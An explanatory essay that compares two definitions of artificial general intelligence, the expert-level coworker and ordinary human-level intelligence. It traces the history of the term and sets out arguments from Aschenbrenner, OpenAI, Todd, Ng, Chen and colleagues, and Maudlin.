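# Two definitions of artificial general intelligence: the expert-level coworker and human-level intelligence

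## What the two definitions say and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is capable across a wide range of tasks rather than in only one field. Most people who use the term roughly agree on this, but they disagree about how capable the system has to be.

A program with the mental abilities of a typical adult could plan a family trip on a budget, learn a card game from one explanation, follow the plot of a film and help a neighbor fill in an insurance form. Like most people, it could not run a chemistry project or find the flaw in a merger contract. Some writers would call this program AGI because it has the general intelligence of an ordinary person. Others would say that AGI has yet to arrive, because no laboratory or law firm would take the program on as an expert.

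Under the human-level definition, AGI is AI that matches the general intelligence of ordinary people. Under the coworker definition, AGI is AI that is as capable as PhDs or experts and can do their work as a colleague would.

The wording of the coworker definition comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024, in the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* of *Situational Awareness*, he described AGI as models "as smart as PhDs or experts that can work beside us as coworkers". He reached this description by comparing the abilities of OpenAI's language models to those of children at different stages of school. GPT-2 (2019) was roughly at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) a smart high schooler, and he expected another jump of about the same size by 2027. He called such comparisons with human intelligence "difficult and flawed",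 but still informative. His definition also requires that the system be able to work, so a program that does very well on doctoral exams but cannot carry a project through would not qualify. By this he meant something close to a drop-in remote worker: an AI that a company can give a remote job and onboard like a new employee.

The human-level definition has no single author. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, summarizes two related definitions. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom (2016) wrote of machines able to practice most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a well-educated adult, a somewhat higher standard than the ordinary person, across ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception. They drew these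 domains from a psychological theory of human cognition. Their team included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to Fortune (2026).

### Narrow AI and the origin of the term

AI research began in the 1950s with the goal of building thinking machines. According to the computer scientist Pei Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the mainstream of the field turned to specialized problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original goal had proved so hard. This work produced narrow AI, or programs that show intelligence in one area, such as playing chess, diagnosing disease or proving theorems. The best-known is Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess.

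The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would destabilize relations between military powers. He used "advanced AGI" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace people in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples included managing a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud thought AI would likely develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence.

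Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, had not seen that paper. According to his *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond", under the working title "Real AI". The title implied that narrow AI wasn't real, so he emailed friends for something less provocative. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalled in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he thought it lacked "a certain pizazz", but nobody had sent a better suggestion. He and Pennachin rejected "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil favored, because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive of programs like Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines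 have minds. "General intelligence" was also an established term in psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor, *g*, that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and Wang dates it to 2006. About 40 researchers attended a first workshop in 2006, and a conference series and a journal followed within three years. Wang writes that many of them saw AGI as the original AI, with a letter added to distinguish it from specialized work. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, called the term "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). She said the term divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else, although some of the narrow work later helped the whole field.

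The founders of the new field defined the term without setting a human standard, whether expert or ordinary. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel describe a program that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and that controls itself autonomously. Neither side of the present dispute can therefore claim the term's original meaning.

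Companies later wrote their own definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* used a different test, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which kept AGI in the company's mission but did not define it.

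### Generality and level

Generality is how many different kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does them. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), treats them as independent dimensions and contrasts a pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator is far better at arithmetic than any human but can do nothing else, so it has a very high level and almost no generality. The language models were the opposite. GPT-2 could continue a story, answer simple questions about a passage and summarize an article without a separate program for each, but it did these tasks badly. By Aschenbrenner's account it could hardly count to five without a mistake, and its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

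A person who cares only about generality can therefore date AGI very early. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He also complained that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at most or all cognitive tasks. In a 2010 paper, Goertzel formally defined generality of intelligence separately from degree of intelligence. He told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

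Generality also has degrees, and Pennachin and Goertzel concede that human intelligence is "not all that general". Most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when the same problem describes a familiar social situation, because evolution fitted human minds to some problems and not others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people, because different problems require different abilities, some of which work against each other.

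How wide, then, does "general" have to be? Wang sorts the answers into four:

- The system can solve all problems. Critics attack this version, but no AGI researcher has proposed it.
- It can solve all problems that humans can solve.
- It can solve all problems that any computer could solve, an ideal that theorists can state exactly and nobody can build.
- It can at least attempt any problem that it can represent.

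The coworker definition and the human-level definition both fall under the second answer, the most widely accepted one, in which AI is measured against humans. They differ mostly in the level they require, meaning which humans the AI is compared with, how good it must be, and at what tasks.

### Four choices in every definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which people to compare the system with (the reference group), which tasks count, what share of those tasks the system must manage, and whether to measure what it can already do or what it can learn.

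Reference groups range from the typical human to the best person in each field. At the high end is Ryan Greenblatt's "Top human-Expert Dominating AI" (2024), which Sarma and colleagues list among the definitions of AGI and which must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A typical human cannot practice most professions, so Müller and Bostrom's phrase, taken literally, would require an AI dentist only to match someone with no dental training. Sarma and colleagues read it as the typical practitioner, a much more demanding standard. Aschenbrenner's "PhDs or experts" is also ambiguous, because it could describe a system with the knowledge of one PhD or a very different system with the knowledge of all of them. The difference shows in the results on GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that he cites. PhDs answer about 80 percent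 correctly in their own field, while PhDs from other sciences barely beat chance, even with Google and half an hour or more.

Definitions of AGI have changed more in the tasks they cover than in the people they compare machines with. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car, and Gubrud's systems were to fly planes. But robots stayed clumsy. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions then dropped physical tasks, until AGI meant what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organization that tests AI models, uses this narrower sense. It defines AGI as AI that takes over the vast majority of non-physical work "at an expert level", including projects that last months. OpenAI's charter limits the tasks to economically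 valuable work. Nobody pays people to follow a friend's joke or find their way home, so on a strict reading a system could fail at both and still be AGI.

The choice of tasks can make a large difference to forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labor only by 2116. These forecasts are now old, so the 69-year gap between two similar-sounding targets is more useful than the dates themselves.

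The definitions also differ in the share of tasks a system must be able to do. Gubrud wrote "essentially any", Greenblatt "virtually all", METR "the vast majority" and OpenAI "most". Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI's charter leaves open both which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Read literally, "most" would let a system fail at nearly half of the tasks. The share also depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or wages, because a few highly paid kinds of work could outweigh many low-paid ones.

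The last choice separates the early AGI researchers from most people who use the term today. In the 1950s programmers built the General Problem Solver, which solved several sorts of puzzle by breaking a goal into smaller goals until each was simple enough to handle. Pennachin and Goertzel deny that these were "really general problems", because the program learned nothing, and they think only a system that learns can be intelligent. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel defined AGI by its ability to learn, as a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". In a later book, they included the ability to generalize to fundamentally new areas. A bright ten-year-old does well by that measure but would fail nearly any test of professional results. A program that had a lawyer's knowledge but could never add to it would do badly by that measure, even though it could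 pass tests of legal work.

The entries below compare eight definitions on the four choices. Those for Müller and Bostrom, Greenblatt, and Hendrycks and colleagues are based on summaries by Sarma and colleagues. Language models drafted most of the text of those summaries, and the RAND team checked it.

| Definition | Reference group | Tasks that count | Share | Results or learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
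| Gubrud, 1997 | Humans, no level given | Industrial and military operations, physical ones included | "Essentially any" phase | Mainly results |
| Wang and Goertzel, 2007 | None | Problems in any domain | Any, given experience | Learning |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2016 | Typical human | Human professions | Most | Results |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Humans, no level given | Economically valuable work | Most | Results |
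| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | PhDs or experts | Work of a colleague | Not stated | Results |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Best professionals | Cognitive tasks | Virtually all | Both |
| METR, undated | Experts | Non-physical work | Vast majority | Results |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | Across all ten | Results on adapted psychological tests |

Experts first appear as the reference group in the definitions from Aschenbrenner, Greenblatt and METR, whose briefing cites sources from 2025. Gubrud and OpenAI refer simply to humans, which could mean a supermarket cashier or a professor of law. The two camps also differ in what they compare. Aschenbrenner compares the system with people at work, while Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with people taking tests of reasoning and memory. A system could do well on one comparison and poorly on the other, whichever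 people set the standard. Müller and Bostrom combine an ordinary reference group with professional work, so their definition belongs partly to each camp.

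## The case for the expert-level coworker

Aschenbrenner reached his definition through a forecast. In *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that the effective computing power behind language models, which counts better training methods as equivalent to more chips, had grown between 30,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected it to grow roughly another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027. By his account, the earlier growth had taken the models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high schooler, about three times as fast as a child develops. He thought a similar increase would probably take them past PhDs and the best experts in a field.

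Aschenbrenner's evidence that AI had reached high school level was mostly exam results. GPT-4 beat the vast majority of high schoolers on the SAT and on Advanced Placement tests. But a PhD also requires years of work on a project, much of it on ideas that fail, so showing that an AI has reached that level requires a different kind of evidence. In January 2023 GPT-3.5 got a D on a midterm written by the economist Bryan Caplan, who then bet that no AI would get an A by 2029. GPT-4 got one two months later. Aschenbrenner uses this story to argue against people who doubt AI progress, but it also shows the limits of exams as evidence, because GPT-4 still could not do an economist's job.

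He acknowledged that progress might stall and leave the world with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". Near the end of the essay, he complained that people had begun to call any really good chatbot AGI, and he tightened his own definition to a system that could fully automate his job or his friends' jobs, including all the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

### What "coworker" adds to "expert"

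Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes ago. The new hire may know a lot about accounting or chemistry but has not read the company's documents, met the team or heard how the last project went wrong. A month later the same person is useful, though no more intelligent. Aschenbrenner called this initial lack of context the onboarding problem, and he thought companies might solve it by letting models read far more text at once.

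A colleague also has to be able to keep working on a long task. Software engineers, for example, may spend weeks planning a change, writing it in parts, testing the parts and fixing what breaks. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Aschenbrenner supposed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens, and three months to about 3 million. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, or a few minutes' worth. The conversion is crude, as he said, but it explains why he thought a model could have an expert's knowledge and still be of little use as an employee.

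A coworker also has to ask for help. Aschenbrenner's remote worker joins video calls, messages its colleagues and consults them when a project requires it. An exam doesn't test this, because the candidate is given everything they need. At work an important document is often missing, and a junior lawyer who notices and asks for it is more useful than one who guesses. To ask, a system has to recognize when it doesn't know something. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts a sense of one's own confidence among the "metacognitive" skills, those that involve thinking about one's own thinking.

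Learning on the job is harder to pin down. Aschenbrenner described a model that read a dictionary and a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and then translated it about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But the model could not turn what it had read into a lasting skill the way people do with practice. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* lists learning a new job alongside learning to drive in a few dozen hours and working out a puzzle's rule from two or three examples, and asks whether these are all one skill. If they are not, a system could become very good at puzzles and still be poor at learning a job.

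These four abilities were still disputed in 2026. In a podcast episode recorded that July, Wiblin (2026) named the gap between clean tasks and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The experiments he discussed include a real cafe and a shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

A missing ability of this kind may be due to the model itself or to its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Aschenbrenner attributed such gaps mostly to the harness and the later stages of training. He cited METR's tests of GPT-4, in which the same underlying model completed 5 percent of the tasks in its raw form, 20 percent in the version OpenAI released, and nearly 40 percent after better training and tools. On this view, most of the intelligence was already in the model and companies only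 had to make it usable. Todd disagrees. Some of the gaps look to him like gaps in basic skill, and even if the rest is only a matter of software, somebody still has to build it. Todd's second point is enough to settle the question for the coworker definition, since an employer can only hire a system that exists.

### AI research as the decisive job

Aschenbrenner cared more about AI research, his own field, than about any other job an AI remote worker might do. He explains why in chapter II of *Situational Awareness*, "From AGI to Superintelligence". AI researchers read papers, think of an idea, program an experiment, interpret the result and start again, all on a computer, whereas a biologist needs a laboratory. An AI that could do an AI researcher's job would therefore not need a robot body, and its work would produce better AI, which could do the job better still.

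Much of this argument depends on how many automated researchers a company could run. Once it has trained and onboarded one, it can make copies. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, when a leading laboratory at the time had a few hundred. He thought they could fit a decade of progress in training methods into a year or less. His example of a worker to copy was Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's most admired researchers, which is a higher standard than the "PhDs or experts" of his first chapter.

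Aschenbrenner took several objections seriously. Experiments need computing power, and a million extra researchers would not bring any more of it. He considered this the most important bottleneck, but he still expected the researchers to get ten times as much from the same machines by making fewer mistakes and choosing better experiments. His friend James Bradbury asked why, if extra researchers help so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading laboratories. That is a good question, but it bears more on how fast progress would be than on whether this is the right threshold.

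Aschenbrenner insisted on *full* automation because of another bottleneck. If an AI does 70 percent of a researcher's job, the people who do the remaining 30 percent soon limit the pace, and the laboratory gains much less than one might expect. He expected the last tenth of the job to be especially hard to automate and thought it might delay matters by a couple of years. A "coworker" in this more exact sense can complete a whole project on its own, whereas even an excellent assistant needs a person involved at every stage.

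By 2026 AI companies were describing this as close at hand. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that AI tools were already speeding up scientists and automating parts of research and development. He divided the AI researcher's job into skills that one can track separately, such as reproducing a published result, combining known techniques to solve a technical problem, and making AI systems run more efficiently. Partial automation does not meet Aschenbrenner's bar, though, and a list of skills cannot show when a system has met it. By Todd's test, AI has automated the research once a laboratory would slow down more from switching off the AI than from firing all its human researchers.

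One problem with using AI research as the test of *general* intelligence is that a system might do it superbly and still be unable to run a call center or plan a conference. Todd accepts that AI may automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. Aschenbrenner argued that research is "enough", because the automated researchers would quickly remove the remaining obstacles in other fields, including robotics. He may be right, but this is a prediction about what such a system would lead to, and it does not make the system general when it first arrives.

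### From Nilsson's cleaner to Amodei's geniuses

Before language models existed, people had already proposed testing AI by giving it a job, but they had very different workers in mind.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes him as saying that AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do. In his lecture slides, he listed the jobs of meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. The test compares machines with the people who normally hold these jobs, so it requires expertise only where the job does.

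The employment test is more demanding than it sounds. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks it above two others. The coffee test goes back to a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that nobody would ever build a robot able to walk into a strange house and make a cup of coffee. In Goertzel's robot college student test, a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes like everyone else and gets its degree. A degree involves only one course of study, while the jobs on Nilsson's list cover most of a city's working population.

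Nilsson's version also includes physical work, while most later versions do not. One objection to Aschenbrenner's remote worker is that it leaves out a large part of what people can do. He acknowledged that his automated researchers might be unable to "walk around the office or make coffee", but thought this would hardly matter because they could still do machine learning research. A simpler defense is that many people have a colleague on another continent whom they have never met, and still consider that person a full colleague. These replies show that an AI could do a great deal of important work without manual skill, but they don't show that manual skill is no part of general intelligence. Nilsson would still have marked the system down for being unable to clean hotel rooms.

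The same complaint is weaker when applied to social abilities. A remote worker has to calm an angry customer, notice that a colleague has misunderstood the plan, and recognize when a supplier is lying. In early 2026, Todd listed "adversarial social interactions" among the things AI still did worse than almost anyone, such as managing a vending machine while somebody tries to scam it. So the coworker definition tests the social skills that work requires, but not others, such as comforting a child or being good company.

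OpenAI moved to a work-based definition after starting with a different goal. When Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015, they set out to build a computer that could "think like a human in every way", according to New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023). OpenAI released its charter in April 2018, as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported, and defined AGI there by what it can do for the economy.

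The charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, which rules out a tool that needs a person at every step. The systems must also "outperform" humans, so one that only matched human accountants would not qualify in accounting. OpenAI didn't specify which humans, but trained people do most paid work, so the natural comparison is with the practitioners of each occupation, few of whom have PhDs. Todd reads the definition this way, as requiring that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job. OpenAI also didn't limit the work to what people do at a computer, so a system that could not wire a house or look after a patient could meet Aschenbrenner's definition and still fall short of the charter's.

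OpenAI attached a promise to this definition. If a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Applying the promise requires deciding what counts as success, and therefore what "most economically valuable work" means. The company's contract with Microsoft later gave the same words financial importance.

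Critics object that this kind of definition measures economic value, not intelligence. They have a point, because the value of work depends on wages, laws and fashion. If a government banned AI from practicing law, no system would become less intelligent. And once machines do a task for pennies, it may no longer count as economically valuable. Aschenbrenner avoids the legal part of the problem by asking only whether a system *could* do the job, and he treats regulation in medicine or law as something that slows the rollout. In principle, fixing the list of jobs and wages at some date would easily solve the problem of changing prices, but OpenAI never did this.

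A defender can also argue that jobs are good evidence of intelligence because they contain whatever problems the world produced, and nobody designed them to suit a machine. An early comment in Foresight Institute's *AI* adds that a test based on human jobs also settles when AI will have a major economic impact, which is part of the reason for linking the definition to money. The defender cannot turn the charter into a theory of intelligence, though, because under it an ability nobody pays for doesn't count, however much thought it takes.

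### Altman's median coworker

Altman has described a coworker less skilled than an expert. New York Magazine quoted him in 2023 as equating AGI with "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker", and called the phrase "median human" tone-deaf. Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, found the comparison "a bit offensive" and worrying, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*. The artist Jon Lam said it had "Eugenics/classist vibes" and accused AI executives of using dehumanizing language so that nobody would care about the people whose jobs they meant to take.

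The critics objected to ranking people and treating those in the middle as the ones to replace. Their objection does not show that the definition describes a machine incorrectly. But anyone who compares AI with human workers also says something about the workers, and "as good as an expert" is less offensive only because it directly insults fewer people.

Altman also said that AGI could do anything "you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing just behind a computer", including learning to be a doctor or a very competent programmer. Daniel Miessler (2023), in *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, doubted that the median human could do this. The median IQ is 100, and he guessed that a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs something more like 120. Miessler gave no data for the figure, and IQ is a rough guide to who can do what. Still, the tension he found is real, because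 Altman likens the coworker to an average person but says it could learn occupations that most average people never enter.

Miessler thought the worker's ability to learn was the important part. An employer could hire this worker, teach it anything from paperwork to giving lectures, and then hire a thousand more. On this reading, Altman's standard describes a new hire who can be trained, while Aschenbrenner's describes a fully trained professional.

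"Coworker" and "expert" are separate conditions, and a system can meet either without the other. A reliable trainee who answers the phones, remembers yesterday's instructions and asks when unsure is a coworker but not an expert. A program that answers doctoral questions in chemistry but loses track of a project after an hour is an expert but not a coworker. Aschenbrenner requires both, while Altman's plainer wording requires only the coworker. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* reports that Altman expected the coworker to arrive first, with AI taking over average services while human experts stayed ahead in their own fields. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a system that can generalize and take over human work in many areas, without specifying a level of skill.

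Altman kept linking AGI to employment even after he had tired of the term. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, according to Fortune (2025). PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that he called AGI "a very sloppy term" in an interview published the same month.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sets a standard at the opposite end from the median human. Todd quotes his phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacentre". A genius is a much higher standard than a PhD, which universities award to many thousands of people every year. Amodei also describes a population rather than a single hire. A country of geniuses would be closer to Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers than to anything an employer has ever taken on, so the word "coworker" hardly fits.

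### Why a job and not an exam

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng (2026) turns the idea into a procedure he calls the Turing-AGI Test. The test subject, either a computer or a skilled human professional, gets access to a computer with an internet connection, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call center operator and then taking calls, with feedback throughout. A computer passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human.

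Ng's worker is skilled but need not have been to university. He believes the public uses AGI in this sense, since people assume a computer as intelligent as they are could do the work of someone they might hire. He was also trying to reduce the hype around the term. He wrote that businesses that promise AGI within a few quarters usually use a much lower standard, and he had seen the confusion mislead high school students choosing what to study and executives choosing what to fund.

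Ng's main argument is that a job is harder to game than an exam. Developers know the standard test sets in advance, so they adjust their models to them, at least indirectly. Each set also covers only a small part of intelligence. In his test, nobody learns what the job is until it begins. The original Turing test had the same advantage, because judges could ask whatever they liked, but it rewarded the wrong behavior. In the Loebner Prize competition, programs did well on it by imitating human typing errors.

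Exams have a further weakness when the candidate is a machine. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that people designed exams to compare humans with one another, and took for granted that every candidate has the basic features of human intelligence. Examiners can assume that a law student who writes a good answer about negligence can also read a client's letter and remember it the next day, but they have no reason to assume this of a program. The blogger amistrongeryet, in *Beyond the Turing Test*, attributes AI's good exam results to shallow reasoning combined with vast knowledge, and asks whether an AI can "hold down a job".

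Keeping the job secret does not fully prevent a company from training for the test. It could train its system on call center work in general, as it now does with exam questions, and a pass would then show little about the system's ability to do work involving conferences or chemistry. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who also judges AGI by agents that do real work, chose two jobs to make his discussion concrete and conceded that he could have chosen others. Ng does not specify how many jobs a system must try. The judges would need a wide selection to learn much about generality. Each job would take several days and require a human professional to do the same work for comparison, so the test would cost far more than marking an exam.

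### Why a specialist

Ng's argument supports using jobs as the test, but it doesn't specify how well the AI should do them. Todd bases the standard on how people hire. Language models can already do things that most humans can't, such as winning a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad, but Todd says that being able to "beat randomly selected humans isn't very interesting". For most jobs, employers look for someone who specializes in the work, so he thinks the AI has to match a specialist.

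This argument is hard to fault when the question is whether AI can replace workers. A hospital that needs a radiologist compares an AI with other radiologists, not with people untrained in reading scans. But the argument supports a lower standard than "PhDs or experts" suggests. Good receptionists and good roofers are also specialists in Todd's sense, and for most jobs, matching the person an employer would hire means matching an ordinary competent practitioner.

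Employers also hire apprentices and graduates who cannot do the job yet, because they expect them to learn, and Altman's trainable coworker would appeal to them for the same reason. A company might also choose an AI somewhat worse than its human specialists if it cost a hundredth as much, or refuse a better one that cost more. Todd includes price in his list of the kinds of AI he thinks matter most, one of which does most of the important remote work for no more than a skilled human would charge. The hiring argument therefore makes it clear which humans an AI should be compared with, but less clear how close to them it must come. It also requires one system to match a different specialist in every occupation, which no single person can do.

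### When AI becomes part of the labor supply

Todd's other reason for a demanding standard is the economic effect of meeting it. He thinks an AI with a narrower range of abilities than a human's will remain a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can do would act more like an addition to the workforce. He writes that electricity, computers and the internet were enormous changes, yet the economy kept growing at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year. An AI that could replace workers rather than just help them might break that pattern, because companies can copy software much faster than anyone can raise and educate people.

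80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* also assumes that a "true AI worker" will exist at some point. It traces three feedback loops that could follow, beginning with AI that improves AI. Todd describes another in which AI automates the production of the chips, solar panels and software needed to make and run more AI. He would rather people not call a system AGI until it could cause changes of this size, because if they hear that AGI is already here and life goes on as usual, they will conclude that it was never a big deal.

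Aschenbrenner adds a reason the change might be sudden. Rebuilding a company's procedures around a half-capable model is slow, tedious work. A drop-in remote worker doesn't require it, because the company already knows how to take on a new employee. He thought it plausible that many businesses would still be struggling with half-capable models when the drop-in worker arrived, so the economic benefits would come in a jump. This is the best defense of the coworker definition against Goertzel's remark that the human level is an arbitrary point. It may be arbitrary as a measure of intelligence, but organizations have built their offices, contracts and training around human workers, which makes an AI much easier to use once it can fit into them.

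Historically, new technology has often changed the whole process of doing a job instead of copying how a person did it, as Davis observes. A dishwasher, for example, cleans dishes without scrubbing them at a sink. If AI does the same, firms may reorganize around systems that no one would call colleagues, and large economic changes could come well before any AI could hold an ordinary job. Todd grants that an AI could be transformative without being very general, for instance by being amazing at scientific research and useless at most other work. For people who mainly want warning of such changes, the arrival of an AI coworker may be too late a signal.

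## The case for ordinary human-level intelligence

Supporters of the human-level definition start from people, the one example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. The best-known version of their argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February. Its authors, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, answer yes and hold that current large language models have general intelligence in the same sense that people do.

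### From people to language models

The argument begins with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, its proponents think any exact threshold would be arbitrary but that clear cases are enough to work with, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't. They require both breadth and depth, which roughly correspond to generality and level.

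In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a reader quotes the article as drawing on cases "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". Einstein could do things that an average adult cannot, but both clearly have general intelligence. General intelligence must therefore come in degrees, and a system does not need to be a genius to have some.

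The next step is to drop any requirement that people themselves fail to meet. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that a generally intelligent system may make mistakes, because even specialists make them in their own fields. It does not have to master every subject or work like a human brain. It also does not have to surpass people, which would make it a superintelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, told Johnson that people often expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, "but no individual human can do that".

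That leaves the question of evidence. Nobody looks inside a new neighbor's head to check for understanding. People talk to the neighbor, see how she deals with problems and conclude that she is intelligent. Chen and colleagues want to judge AI in the same way, and Johnson describes three tiers of evidence that they use:

- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at San Diego found that judges in such a test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.
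- The expert tier calls for gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier calls for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and co-authors judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They did not require the third, since very few people reach it. Chen concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

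Most people could not reach the expert tier either, so it is an odd test of ordinary intelligence. The paper treats those results as more evidence than is needed, because we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. But we do so partly because human abilities usually occur together. Davis's point about exams also applies to medals, which are weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person.

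The argument also assumes that people have general intelligence, which Gopnik denies. Chen and colleagues set views like hers aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI, and they think Turing would have shared their assumption. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, isn't sure he would have. He points out that Turing's 1950 paper asks whether machines can *think*, and that the word "intelligence" appears only once after the title. The human-level definition doesn't depend much on this assumption, because even if people have only a collection of separate abilities and no general intelligence, one can still ask whether a machine has the same collection.

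### Whether behavior is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the definition itself. In a comment on Daily Nous, he imagines an enormous look-up table that pairs every message a person could type with a sensible reply. A machine that found the right entry would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, because the intelligence would belong to the people who had filled in the table.

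No one could build such a table, because a vocabulary of just 10,000 words allows 10<sup>200</sup> possible strings of 50 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin accepts this but thinks it makes no difference, because if an unintelligent system could produce the right behavior even in principle, then intelligence cannot simply be that behavior.

This objection works against the definition, but Chen and colleagues also use behavior as evidence of intelligence, and for that purpose the size of the system matters. A language model is tiny compared with the table, so it cannot have stored a reply to every message and must produce most of its answers from something far more compact. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent,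 which is the point in dispute.

Maudlin's argument about evidence is harder to answer. Engineers built language models and trained them on human writing, so a well-written answer from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a person. Similarly, a shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough if she learns that many people have been making convincing imitations. She can still cut the apple open, though, and researchers can set a model problems that nobody has written about. That would not satisfy Maudlin, who replied "No, of course not" when another reader asked whether any performance could persuade him on its own.

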